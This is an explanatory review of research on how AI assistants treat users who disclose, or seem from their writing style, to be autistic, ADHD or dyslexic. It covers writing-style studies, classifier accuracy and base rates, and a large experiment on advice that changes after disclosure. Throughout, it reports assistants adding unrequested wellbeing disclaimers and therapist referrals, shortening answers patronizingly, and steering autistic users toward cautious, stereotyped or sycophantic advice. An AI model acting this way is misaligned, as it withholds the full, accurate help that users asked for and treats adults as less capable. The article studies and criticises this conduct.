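# How AI assistants respond to users whose writing or reasoning style suggests neurodivergence

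## Neurodivergent communication and how an assistant can misjudge it

Neurodivergent people have minds that work differently from those of the neurotypical majority, as in autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or dyslexia. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 15 to 20 percent of the world's population is neurodivergent. Many of these people use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies by training on very large amounts of text. An assistant often has little more than the user's typed words to go on, and some neurodivergent people write differently from most of the text. The concern is that assistants respond to this difference as if something were wrong with the person.

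In an invented example, a user writes four paragraphs about the Hammond organ, a 1930s electric instrument that generates its notes with gears and toothed wheels. She lists the gear ratio behind each of the twelve notes in the scale, works out how far each note is from standard tuning, and asks whether the author of an old service manual meant the word "exact" literally. An assistant could answer by explaining that gears have whole numbers of teeth, so the ratio between two shafts is always a fraction, while the semitone of standard tuning is the twelfth root of two, which no fraction equals. The manual therefore cannot be right about every note. Another assistant shortens that explanation to two sentences, then tells her that she seems to be putting a lot of energy into this, that breaks are important, and that a professional can help if her thoughts feel hard to switch off.

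She had not mentioned distress, lost sleep or a diagnosis. The only possible basis for the remark is the length, literalness and subject of her message. The remark would be out of place even if she were autistic, because someone could guess that correctly and still not know how she feels.

### Autism, ADHD and dyslexia in text

Clinicians define autism by lifelong difficulties in social communication together with repetitive behaviour, narrow interests and unusual sensory responses. *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) lists several habits of autistic language from earlier research that could also appear in writing: directness, literalness, a formal or "pedantic" register, and repeated words and phrases. Most of that research concerns speech. ADHD affects attention and impulse control, and someone who has it may send a request in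 bursts or change subject halfway through, as many people without it also do. Dyslexia affects reading and spelling. It may cause misspellings in a message, though a spellchecker can remove them, and reading a long reply can be harder for the user than writing the request. Carik and colleagues analysed Reddit discussions of language models and found people with reading and writing difficulties asking for alternatives to text.

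None of these habits is universal among people with the diagnosis. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* reports that autistic pairs leave longer silences on average, but that the pairs vary considerably. *Neurodiversity as an epistemic stress test for psychotherapy and health care* argues against any single set of accommodations, because some neurodivergent people want less stimulation and a slower pace, while others want more structure, more feedback and a faster answer. The research also covers some conditions more than others. When Carik and colleagues searched Reddit for posts about AI, they collected 705 from autism communities and 501 from ADHD communities, but only 58 from dyslexia communities. Most of what follows therefore concerns autism, and extending it to ADHD or dyslexia is reasoning by analogy.

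### The double empathy problem

Psychologists have often explained autistic people's social difficulties as a deficit in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and intend. Milton (2012) objected in *On the Ontological Status of Autism* that non-autistic people are frequently just as wrong about what autistic people think and intend. He called this the double empathy problem, "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". On this view, the misunderstanding comes from a mismatch between the two people rather than a deficit in either of them.

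Such failures still burden autistic people more, because they meet them daily and have had to learn neurotypical customs to get by, while non-autistic people rarely encounter them. Milton also wrote that someone who regards their own manner as normal tends to respond by labelling the other person, which treats the problem as that person's and lets the labeller avoid doubting their own reading. The wellbeing remark to the organ enthusiast follows this pattern.

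Experiments have given the idea mixed support. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues had 72 adults play a version of the children's game telephone in nine chains of eight people. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person a surreal story with 30 details to score, and each person retold it to the next. On average, people passed on 13.0 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains, where rapport also tended to be lower.

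Part of that gap appeared at the first link. Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, and these people passed on fewer details than the first tellers in the other chains. When the researchers rescored each chain against its own starting point, the mixed chains still did worse, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggested, as one possible explanation, that the first tellers knew they were in a mixed chain and simplified the story, thinking this would help an autistic listener. If so, the listeners lost information because someone was trying to be kind, much as a user does when an assistant shortens an answer for her own good.

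The breakdown did not reappear in a larger study. In *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) recruited 311 people at three sites in Britain and the United States, registered their predictions in advance and added a factual passage to the story. Mixed chains passed on as much as the others. The data favoured a statistical model that ignored chain type, by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Rapport was highest in the non-autistic chains, although the team had expected it to be high in both kinds of matched chain. Wilks and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, also found that mixed chains did no worse when 310 adults taught one another to twist a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog.

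Several things might account for the change. The new sample was more varied in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, which could have masked an effect of neurotype. Its younger participants may have worked harder to seem neurotypical. And retelling a story in one direction leaves out most of what makes real conversation difficult. But if the theory can be defended only with explanations like these, the case for it is somewhat weak. Livingston and colleagues (2024) had already complained in *The double empathy problem* that researchers define the idea poorly and confuse it with other constructs.

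In both story experiments, autistic people passed information to each other about as accurately as non-autistic people did, though in the larger study the chains of autistic people lost details of the fictional story somewhat faster. This makes it hard to defend a blanket assumption that autistic people have a communication deficit. The experiments do not establish that communication between autistic and non-autistic people reliably fails, and they did not test communication with machines.

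Research on first impressions is more relevant to assistants because some of it uses text. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, showed 214 students ten-second extracts from mock auditions by 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. The students, who did not know that the study was about autism, rated the autistic adults less favourably from video, sound alone and even a still image, but not from a written transcript. This result may not apply to messages sent to an assistant, because a transcript of ten seconds of speech lacks the layout, spelling and length of a typed message. Children may also judge transcripts of autistic speakers more harshly than students do. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself* describes earlier work in which six- to nine-year-olds were less keen to befriend autistic children even on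 the basis of transcribed speech.

### Masking

Many autistic people respond to unfavourable judgements by masking, or hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. They may rehearse small talk, copy other people's expressions or hold back a correction they want to make. *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (Hodge and Meltzoff, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of masking, which researchers also call camouflaging. More masking was associated with more depression in 20 of the 24 studies that examined depression, more anxiety in 18 of 21 and more stress in 8 of 9. Most of the associations with depression were small or moderate.

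Whether masking causes the distress is less certain. In one longitudinal study, masking at the outset did not predict later changes in depression or anxiety. Masking is similarly associated with distress in non-autistic people, and some autistic interviewees reported satisfaction at doing it well. Hodge and Meltzoff conclude that anyone designing an intervention should be cautious about encouraging masking, and the evidence doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion.

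Assistants can relieve the pressure to mask or add to it. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes one autistic user who found it refreshing that "I don't have to mask with an AI", and another who came to run every email through ChatGPT until it "felt like the ultimate masking". An assistant that meets a detailed question with concern could plausibly take away the first user's relief by teaching people to trim and soften their questions. This is an inference from what masking is, and the posts do not document it. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) assesses encouragement to mask as a risk and does not count conformity as success.

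### Five ways to get a reply wrong

Four of the failures below come from reading too much into a user. The last comes from disregarding what the user has said. All the examples are invented.

| Failure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologizing | Treating an ordinary trait, interest or way of speaking as a symptom | "This level of detail can be a sign of hyperfixation." |
| Patronizing | Treating an adult as less able to understand, decide or cope than there is reason to believe | "Ratios are tricky, so let's begin with what a gear is." |
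| Unrequested disclaimer | A warning, caveat or referral to professional help that the user did not ask for and the request does not call for | "If this becomes overwhelming, please contact a therapist." |
| Stereotype-steered advice | Advice that follows a stock picture of a group and not the facts the user gave | "As you're autistic, I'd skip the organ club's dinner." |
| Ignoring a stated need | Disregarding a request about how to communicate or help | A user asks for literal wording and reads that the manual is "pulling your leg". |

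The same remark can be appropriate in one conversation and wrong in another, depending on whether the content of the user's message calls for it. For example, an assistant should refer a user to a doctor when he asks about doubling a dose of medication, and it can reasonably ask about sleep when a user says she has been awake for three days.

An assistant can also pathologize neurodivergence without using clinical vocabulary. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from earlier work in which a user mentioned being "an autistic dad" and the model replied, "I'm sorry to hear that."

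Stereotype-steered advice is the hardest of the five to spot because each instance can look considerate. Wohn and colleagues wrote dilemmas around twelve documented stereotypes of autistic people. In one dilemma, colleagues invite the user for drinks after a draining day, and the user asks whether to rest or join them. Either answer is defensible, so the stereotyping shows only when a model leans further towards staying home for users who say they are autistic. Some of the autistic people the team interviewed found such caution affirming, while others found it infantilizing.

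An assistant also cannot avoid all five failures by treating everyone identically. Some users in the discussions that Carik and colleagues studied complained that answers were too neurotypical and missed how they think. A person who asks for one step at a time, or for no idioms, has told the assistant what it tries to guess in the other four failures.

### Disclosure, stored profiles and style

A model can come to treat a user as neurodivergent in three ways. The most direct is disclosure, where the user states a diagnosis or identity, as in "I am autistic". The second is a stored profile, which carries such a statement, or an earlier guess, into later conversations. The profile may be in a product's memory or in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the conversation begins. The third is style signals, which are features of how someone writes or reasons that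 might lead a reader or model to guess, correctly or not, that they are neurodivergent.

These routes give the user different amounts of control. Someone who discloses chooses to do so, and can compare the answers before and after. The choice is still awkward. In earlier interviews that Wohn and colleagues review, some autistic users felt they had to disclose to get relevant advice, while others feared stigma or a leak of private information. A stored profile can outlast its purpose, so that a fact shared while preparing for a job interview affects an answer about gears months later. When the model responds to style signals, the user has disclosed nothing, so she has no statement to withdraw. The model may simply have learned that expressions of concern tend to follow long, intense messages, without forming any guess about her.

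Researchers know most about how assistants respond when users disclose that they are neurodivergent, partly because disclosure is easy to vary in an experiment. There is little direct evidence on how assistants respond to writing style without disclosure, and findings about the sentence "I am autistic" apply to that case only by analogy.

### A possible source of the neurotypical default

One hypothesis is that the problem comes from how developers train these models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Most of that writing presumably follows majority habits, and much of its material on autism describes autism from outside, as a deficit. In preference training, developers then push the model towards responses that human or AI raters prefer. If those raters reward cushioning, reassurance and a mention of professional help, the model may offer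 them by default, especially after messages similar to those where raters rewarded concern. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) names preference training as one plausible contributor to models' habits of validating, hedging and avoiding harm. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) reports a deficit view in simulated interactions, where the autistic person is treated as the one others must accommodate, and suggests the double empathy problem as a better frame.

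*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that this kind of training encodes neurotypical norms. The researchers had ten models rewrite Reddit sentences in the voice of an autistic person and again in the voice of a neurotypical one. In the usable pairs, both versions preserved the meaning equally well, but the autistic versions kept slightly less of the original wording, a difference of 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, Mistral NeMo, produced empty placeholders for the autistic voice and coherent paraphrases for the neurotypical one. These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the cause, because the models were small open ones that differed in much besides their preference training, and imitating an autistic writer is a different task from answering one. A better test would give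 the same messages to a single model before and after preference training and check whether the unrequested concern appears only after it.

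## What writing style can reveal about a user

An assistant can guess at neurodivergence from style only if neurodivergent people write differently enough to notice in a few messages. Chambers and Kelley (2026) point out in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* that most research on autistic language concerns children and speech. Yet writing may matter more to autistic adults than to others. *Real world evidence for altered communication patterns in individuals with autism* reports that, over four months of phone monitoring, autistic adults preferred written to spoken communication. Most of the studies below use essays, stories or social media posts, so they apply to chat with an assistant only by analogy.

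### Autistic writing

*Analysis of Autistic Adolescents' Essays Using Computer Techniques* (Chojnicka and Wawer, 2024) is the largest comparison of essays. It compared 195 stories by autistic pupils with 138 by other pupils, all written for a Polish school exam at about age fifteen. The autistic pupils used fewer words with positive associations, such as "trust" or "home", and fewer verbs for thoughts and feelings. Their stories also scored as harder to read on a formula based on sentence length and the number of long words. Teachers gave the two groups nearly identical marks.

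The differences were small to moderate. Going by the published test statistics, if one story is picked at random from each group, the autistic pupil's story has the lower share of positive words about 68 percent of the time and is the shorter one about 59 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent for each. Some of the difference may come from the exam, because the autistic pupils sat a separate paper with a slightly different story prompt.

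One study of adults found the opposite difference in length. Merken, Deliens and Geelhand (2025), in *Brief Report—Written Personal Narratives of Autistic and Non-autistic Women*, asked 15 autistic and 15 non-autistic women to write down four emotional memories. The autistic women wrote more and used rarer and more varied words. They used fewer causal connectives (words like "because") and fewer words about thinking, but the researchers found no difference in emotion words.

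*Comparing narrative writing of autistic and non-autistic College students* (2022) describes short stories by 19 autistic and 23 non-autistic students as "more similar than different", although the autistic students made fewer grammatical errors. In *Comparing the writing skills of autistic and nonautistic university students*, 25 autistic students wrote better than 25 non-autistic ones, but the link between autism and writing quality disappeared once the researchers accounted for nonverbal intelligence. An assistant that treated long, precise messages as a sign of autism could easily be detecting ability or education instead.

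Chambers and Kelley worked with much more text, about 60,000 Reddit posts. Posts from autism forums were about as predictable to a language model as posts from general forums, and their sentence lengths varied about as much. The researchers had half-expected autistic people to write more like machines, after several autistic writers reported being falsely accused of using AI. An early AI-text detector from OpenAI flagged 1.9 percent of the autism-forum posts as machine-written, against 1.5 percent of the others. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7 and 1.2 percent. The gap is statistically significant, but a flag is almost useless for telling whether a given author is autistic. The gap between autistic and non-autistic writers may be larger, since some people in autism forums aren't autistic and some people in general forums are.

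### ADHD and dyslexia

The findings on ADHD are even less consistent. *Metacognitive interventions in text production and working memory in students with ADHD* describes a small body of research in which children and young people with ADHD write shorter texts than their peers, with more errors and a poorer vocabulary. But when Wiechmann, Kempa and colleagues (2024) measured 344 features of Reddit posts in *Transparent but Powerful*, users who reported an ADHD diagnosis scored higher than the comparison group on most measures of vocabulary and sentence complexity. The conflict may come from comparing school writing tasks with posts on subjects the writers chose themselves.

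Other reported differences concern what people write about or when they post more than how they write. *Exploring the Behavior of Users With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder on Twitter* found that users with ADHD described their concentration, sleep and time management differently. Ramsay, in *Language of ADHD in adults on social media*, summarises a study of 1,399 adults with self-reported ADHD, who were more likely than matched controls to post between midnight and 6 a.m., though the same is presumably true of night-shift workers and parents of small babies.

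Dyslexia has the clearest effect on writing, at least on spelling. In *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* (Pérez-Litago, Rojas-Guerra and colleagues, 2025), 18 dyslexic and 18 non-dyslexic Spanish-speaking adults wrote in English. The dyslexic group's spelling error rate was 8.5 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the other group, and nothing else about their writing differed reliably. The gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, so if error rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen dyslexic writer would have a higher error rate than a randomly chosen non-dyslexic writer about four times out of five.

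Evidence conflicts on how dyslexia affects writing beyond spelling. *Reactivity of the triple task on writing processes and product* cites research in which dyslexic adults wrote shorter essays with fewer long words, while *Beyond Spelling* cites research in which dyslexic university students wrote as much as their peers. Dyslexic spelling errors also overlap with ordinary ones, as Rello, Bayarri and colleagues (2014) noted in *A Computer-Based Method to Improve the Spelling of Children with Dyslexia*, which catalogued dyslexic children's errors such as "alot" and "littel".

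### How accurate the classifiers are

Several teams have trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to pick out neurodivergent people from their posts. Jaiswal and Washington (2024) did this for autism in *Using #ActuallyAutistic on Twitter for Precision Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, as did Rubio-Martín, García-Ordás and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing ASD detection accuracy*. Wiechmann and colleagues did it for ADHD.

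| Study | Target group | Text | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaiswal and Washington | Twitter users who posted with the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic | 6.5 million tweets from about 189,000 users | 73% of single tweets correct; area under the curve of 0.78 for whole profiles |
| Rubio-Martín and colleagues | Twitter users whose biographies said they were autistic | 90,000 tweets from a pool of 252 users | 87.7% of single tweets correct |
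| Wiechmann and colleagues | Reddit users who reported an ADHD diagnosis | Posts from 24,140 users | Found 79% of the ADHD group; 75% of the users it flagged were in that group |

An area under the curve of 0.78 means that a randomly chosen user of the hashtag would score higher than a randomly chosen control user 78 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but the classifier may not have been detecting style. Before training it, Jaiswal and Washington removed punctuation, capital letters, word endings and common function words, along with terms such as "autistic". This took out much of a person's style and left mostly vocabulary. Recurring topics in the autistic users' tweets included therapy, misdiagnosis and cats.

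The highest score in the table, from Rubio-Martín and colleagues, is probably the least trustworthy. Only 31 of the 252 users in their pool were non-autistic, so each of them supplied about 1,450 of the 45,000 comparison tweets on average. They also split the tweets at random between training and testing, so the same people appeared in both sets. A classifier could do well by learning what those 31 people liked to talk about. Jaiswal and Washington kept each user's tweets within a single set, and their accuracy was lower.

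The ADHD classifier has a similar problem. The comparison group included only people who had never posted in a mental health forum, while the ADHD group's posts about mental health stayed in the data. The classifier may have partly detected a willingness to discuss mental health. It also had up to 200 sentences from each person, far more than most users type before an assistant's first reply.

Some datasets are very small. *Diagnosing autism spectrum disorders using a double deep Q-Network framework* uses only 330 tweets. Classifiers that score well in one setting may also do poorly in another. *Detecting a Proxy for Potential Comorbid ADHD in People Reporting Anxiety Symptoms* (2024) states that its results would probably not hold outside Reddit. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a classifier for symptoms of depression scored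 about 0.9 out of 1 on text like its training data but detected symptoms in sports banter with high confidence. These studies all tested on social media posts rather than ordinary messages to an assistant.

### Other reasons people write this way

Each supposed marker of neurodivergence has more common causes. Someone writing in a second language may sound formal or literal and may misspell words. A person in a hurry drops punctuation and changes subject halfway through. Punctuation also differs between teenagers and retired people. Experts write long, exact messages about narrow subjects, and the organ enthusiast in the earlier example may repair organs for a living.

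Software makes writing style a less reliable clue about a user because it can add errors or hide them. Speech-to-text produces run-on sentences and substitutes words that sound like the intended ones, even for people whose spelling is perfect. *Confronting Lexical Choice and Error Distribution in Written French* cites a report that spellcheckers often conceal the spelling problems of dyslexic students. An autistic person who passes every email through ChatGPT, like the one Ma and colleagues quoted, may leave very little of their own style for a model to detect.

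Labels are also uncertain. Control groups contain undiagnosed people who would qualify for a diagnosis, and people who disclose ADHD may also be autistic without mentioning it. This uncertainty makes it harder to tell the conditions apart and to know how often a classifier is wrong.

### What a flag would mean

Even a fairly accurate classifier would mostly flag the wrong people, because most users don't have the condition. Three numbers determine how often a flag is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of people without it whom the classifier also flags. Prevalence is the share of all users who have it. Then:

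Share of flagged users who have the condition = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

A hypothetical classifier correctly flags 80 percent of autistic users and wrongly flags 10 percent of other users. If 3 percent of users are autistic, which is close to the rate of autism diagnoses that Chambers and Kelley cite for the United States, then 300 of every 10,000 users are autistic. The classifier flags 240 of them and misses 60. It also flags 970 of the 9,700 other users, so only 240 of the 1,210 people it flags, or about one in five, are autistic.

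These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. The results of Rubio-Martín and colleagues imply a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false-positive rate of about 9 percent, so 22 percent of flagged users would have the condition at the same prevalence. The ADHD classifier does worse. If its test set had equal numbers of people with and without ADHD, as the full dataset did, its false-positive rate was about 26 percent, and only about one in twelve flagged users would have ADHD at a prevalence of 3 percent. Healthcare Analytics News made the same point about an earlier ADHD study on Twitter, saying its method was 76 percent accurate in testing but would produce many more false positives in the general population.

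The share of flags that are right depends heavily on prevalence and the false-positive rate. If 15 percent of users are neurodivergent, the low end of the estimate for all conditions together, then 59 percent of flags would be right at the same accuracy. But "neurodivergent" is too broad a label for an assistant to know what would help. For a single condition with a prevalence of 3 percent, the false-positive rate would have to fall below about 2.5 percent before a flag was more likely right than wrong. That rate would also vary between groups. A classifier that relies on spelling, for example, would wrongly flag second-language writers far more often than average.

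### What models infer without being asked

Language models can infer some traits from text. *Beyond PII* (2025) reviews research in which they inferred location, age, income and sex. In most such work, researchers instruct the model to guess. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) describes the standard method, in which an attacker puts someone's text into a prompt that asks for personal attributes. The test prompt in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tells the model to use stylistic cues. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) reports 55 percent accuracy from a user's query alone, over 200 benchmark examples, though a query can reveal traits through its subject as well as its style.

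None of this shows that an assistant makes such guesses when answering an ordinary question. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) inferred sensitive attributes from Reddit comments using fairly simple models, and it suggests that large models may learn the same correlations without anyone intending it. That is plausible, but researchers have to look inside the model to test it.

Researchers can test what a model has encoded about a user with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a conversation. If a probe can recover a user's age from these numbers, the model has encoded something about age without being asked to. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024) reports probes that do this for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. It also reports that the model's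 answers changed when its activations were altered along the directions the probes had found. This matters because a model may encode information that it never uses.

Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied implicit personalization, in which a model changes its answers based on traits it infers from the conversation. They wrote artificial conversations containing stereotypical cues and found that models inferred users' demographic groups from them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user stated a different identity.

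Neither team studied neurodivergence, and a stereotypical hobby is a much stronger cue than a literal turn of phrase. The same method could still help explain why assistants express concern that users didn't ask for. Researchers could train a probe on messages from people with and without a confirmed autism diagnosis, suppress the direction it finds, and see whether the model stops commenting on the user's wellbeing. If the comments continued, the model would more likely be reacting to the message's length or intensity.

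### Whether an assistant should act on a guess

The best reason to act on a guess is that many people don't know they are neurodivergent and so can't disclose it. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80 percent of autistic women were undiagnosed at 18, and Wiechmann and colleagues cite one that fewer than half of people with ADHD symptoms have ever been diagnosed. Others know but would rather not tell a company. If assistants adapt only to users who disclose, both groups get responses designed for neurotypical people.

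Whether the assistant should act on a flag depends on what it would do. When only one flag in five is correct, the assistant misreads about four users for each one it reads correctly, so acting is justified only if the benefit to that one user exceeds four times the average harm to each of the others. Breaking a long answer into clear steps might be justified, since it barely inconveniences most people. Simplifying the content, mentioning autism or recommending a therapist probably wouldn't be. These actions can also harm correctly identified users, in which case greater accuracy wouldn't help.

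Privacy is a reason not to guess, even when the guess would be right. Jaiswal and Washington warned that insurers, universities, employers and governments could misuse a classifier like theirs. They deleted the data and the models because they had not obtained consent from the people whose tweets they used. *Addendum* (Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues, 2024) later revised the paper to stress these concerns. An assistant's guess is also harder to contest than a public label, because the user may never learn of it.

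Privacy law already covers some inferences about health. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats health data as a special category, which companies may process only with explicit consent or on a few other grounds. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. Washington State's My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, for example with machine learning. It is less clear how such rules apply to a temporary pattern in a model's activations that nobody records, but a company would find it much harder to defend storing a note that a user is "probably autistic".

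In most cases the assistant doesn't need to guess whether a user is neurodivergent. The organ enthusiast's message already shows that she wants an exact answer about gear ratios, and a diagnosis would add nothing. When a user's preference is unclear, the assistant can ask whether they would like the answer in steps. That question works equally well for an autistic engineer, a tired parent and someone writing in their third language.

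## Experiments in which users state a diagnosis

When a user writes "I am autistic", the assistant doesn't have to infer this from their style. Researchers can send a model the same request many times with and without that sentence, and attribute any consistent difference in the replies to the disclosure. The results are direct evidence about users who disclose a diagnosis, but not about the effects of style, because a model could respond strongly to a stated diagnosis without responding to style at all.

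In an early study of this kind, published in 2022 before the release of ChatGPT, Smith and colleagues examined how models reacted to users who mentioned parts of their identity. A model replied "I'm sorry to hear that" to an autistic father, and the reply became part of the paper's title. But a single reply can't show how often models respond this way, or whether a disclosure changes what an assistant recommends.

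### Turning stereotypes into dilemmas

Wohn and colleagues set out to measure how chatbots' recommendations change when users say they are autistic. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that Wohn, who grew up autistic, said he would sometimes have been tempted to seek advice from something that seemed objective. He wanted to know how the answers would have changed if he had mentioned his autism.

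The team's dilemmas cover twelve stereotypes, including that autistic people are introverted, obsessive, dangerous, unintelligent, unusually creative or uninterested in romance. Each takes the form "Should I do A or B?" In the romance dilemma, the user feels anxious about a date that friends have arranged. In the obsessiveness dilemma, the user is deciding whether to suggest a favourite film they have seen ten times or try a friend's choice.

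Six models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3) then each wrote 20 variations on every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. The same models answered the scenarios under four conditions. The user gave no personal information in the first, disclosed autism in one of five phrasings in the second, claimed the stereotypical trait (such as being introverted) in the third, and claimed its opposite (such as being extroverted) in the fourth. Each model answered each scenario ten times per condition, for a total of about 345,000 responses.

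The two trait conditions tested whether the dilemmas were valid. If a model gives introverts and extroverts the same advice about a party, its advice about parties can't show whether it treats autistic people as introverts. The trait made a statistically significant difference in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model. Only the dilemmas about seeming mean, where the user wonders whether to point out a coworker's small mistake, failed this test in most models.

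This check was easier to pass than it sounds, because the instructions for writing the variations specified which option suited people with the trait and which suited people without it. The models therefore wrote scenarios in which the trait was supposed to matter. Passing also shows only that a model's advice changes with the trait, and a disclosure of autism could change the same advice for some other reason.

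### How far the advice moved

The researchers measured each change with a relative gap. If P1 is the share of answers that recommend an option with disclosure, and P2 is the share without it, then:

Gap = |P1 − P2| / max(P1, P2)

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest gap for social invitations. It advised declining in 892 of 1,200 answers (about 74 percent) when the user disclosed autism and in 186 of 1,200 (15.5 percent) when the user did not. Dividing the difference of 706 answers by 892 gives a gap of 0.79, on a scale where 0 means disclosure made no difference and 1 means the model recommended the option in only one of the two conditions.

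Disclosing a diagnosis produced a statistically significant shift in the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations. Chance alone would produce about four at the threshold used. Most of the shifts involved four stereotypes, and for all four the advice usually moved towards the more cautious or familiar option. The table pools the published counts for the six models.

| Recommended option | Without disclosure | With disclosure | Models with a significant shift |
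|---|---|---|---|
| Decline a social invitation | 35% | 74% | 6 of 6 |
| Choose a familiar favourite | 42% | 82% | 6 of 6 |
| Stay home instead of going on a date | 34% | 46% | 5 of 6 |
| Let an offence pass instead of confronting someone | 36% | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The first two shifts are very large. Someone who asked these models about ten invitations would be told to decline about seven after disclosing autism, instead of three or four. The shift for confrontation is much smaller. With 1,200 answers in each condition, a change of about four percentage points can be statistically significant, so the count of 36 includes some changes that a user would hardly notice.

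Several stereotypes had little or no effect on the models' advice. No model became significantly more likely to tell autistic users to give up on an intellectually difficult problem, which is some evidence that models don't treat them as less intelligent. Disclosing autism also barely affected advice about pointing out a coworker's mistake. Gemini became slightly more likely to recommend telling a friend an unwelcome truth, and Qwen became slightly less likely to.

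The relative gap can make a small change look large. In the researchers' example, an option that goes from 5 to 10 percent of answers has a gap of 0.5, although the advice changed in only one case out of twenty. Similar relative gaps can also reflect different changes in percentage points. Llama's gap for dating was 0.40 and Qwen's for social invitations was 0.41, but the first was a change of 20 points and the second a change of 30.

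The result also depends on which option one counts. Gemini recommended the familiar favourite in 95 percent of answers with disclosure and 64 percent without, a gap of 0.33. Counting recommendations to try something new instead gives a gap of 0.86 for the same answers. The choice can also change which model has the larger gap. DeepSeek's gap is 0.73 for favourites, more than twice Gemini's, but 0.66 for new things, less than Gemini's. Percentage points avoid this problem because, with two options, a rise in one equals the fall in the other. Disclosure shifted DeepSeek's recommendations by 53 points and Gemini's by 31.

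### Stereotypes, caution or deference to comfort

Advice that matches a stereotype may still have another cause, so the researchers checked whether disclosing a diagnosis changed a model's advice most in the same scenarios where the trait did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose and fell together perfectly across the 120 scenarios. The average correlation ranged from 0.01 for Qwen to 0.33 for DeepSeek. A few individual correlations were much higher, such as 0.60 for Gemini on familiar favourites and 0.55 for Claude on social invitations.

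The weak average correlations suggest that stereotypes explain only part of the shift, but this evidence is fairly limited. Each scenario had only ten answers per condition, so the gap for any one scenario is noisy, and noise biases correlations towards zero.

Across the six models, answers advised declining an invitation 35 percent of the time when the user said nothing personal, 55 percent when the user claimed to be introverted, shy or similar, and 74 percent when the user disclosed autism. Disclosing autism raised the figure more than claiming introversion did in five of the models, and the two had the same effect in Gemini. The models must therefore have been responding to something besides introversion. Perhaps they associated autism with exhaustion or sensory overload, since the original dilemma describes a user drained by a long day.

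Stereotypes explain the models' advice least well in the confrontation dilemmas. The researchers label these dilemmas "dangerous", after the stereotype that autistic people are a threat to others. DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to users who called themselves dangerous or threatening than to users who called themselves calm, but less often to users who disclosed autism than to users who didn't. Llama showed the same pattern. This stereotype therefore probably doesn't explain why the two models were cautious with autistic users.

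General caution would explain only some of the changes in advice after a disclosure. Advice to stay home, decline and let things go became more common, but some other advice became bolder. After a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini told users to push their own unusual idea on a sceptical group in 82 percent of answers, up from 70 percent, and to demand that a coworker stop an annoying habit in 80 percent, up from 71 percent.

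GPT-4o-mini may instead have favoured whatever would make the user most comfortable. Declining when tired, picking a favourite film and asking a coworker to stop all put the user's comfort or preferences first. The researchers similarly describe part of the effect as sycophancy, where a model tells users what they supposedly want to hear, in this case based on a stereotype.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's shifts look more like the stereotype that autistic people lack social skills. When users disclosed a diagnosis, it recommended comforting an upset classmate in 39 percent of answers, down from 60 percent, and recommended practical help with studying in the rest. It also became less likely to recommend sharing a funny personal story. No single explanation seems to fit all six models, so one correction may not work for all of them.

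### What autistic adults thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States, aged 22 to 65, who all reported a formal diagnosis. Wohn conducted the interviews and told participants that he was autistic. Each person saw three charts of how disclosure had changed the models' choices, then three pairs of ordinary written replies. Each pair had one reply with disclosure and one without.

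The dating advice produced the sharpest disagreement. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, and thought such advice could do real damage. Another thought the advice "kind of makes sense" in that situation. On cautious advice in general, one person was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", while another complained that such advice was "keeping you safe" without "helping you be you". The same person sometimes liked the caution in one situation and found it paternalistic in another.

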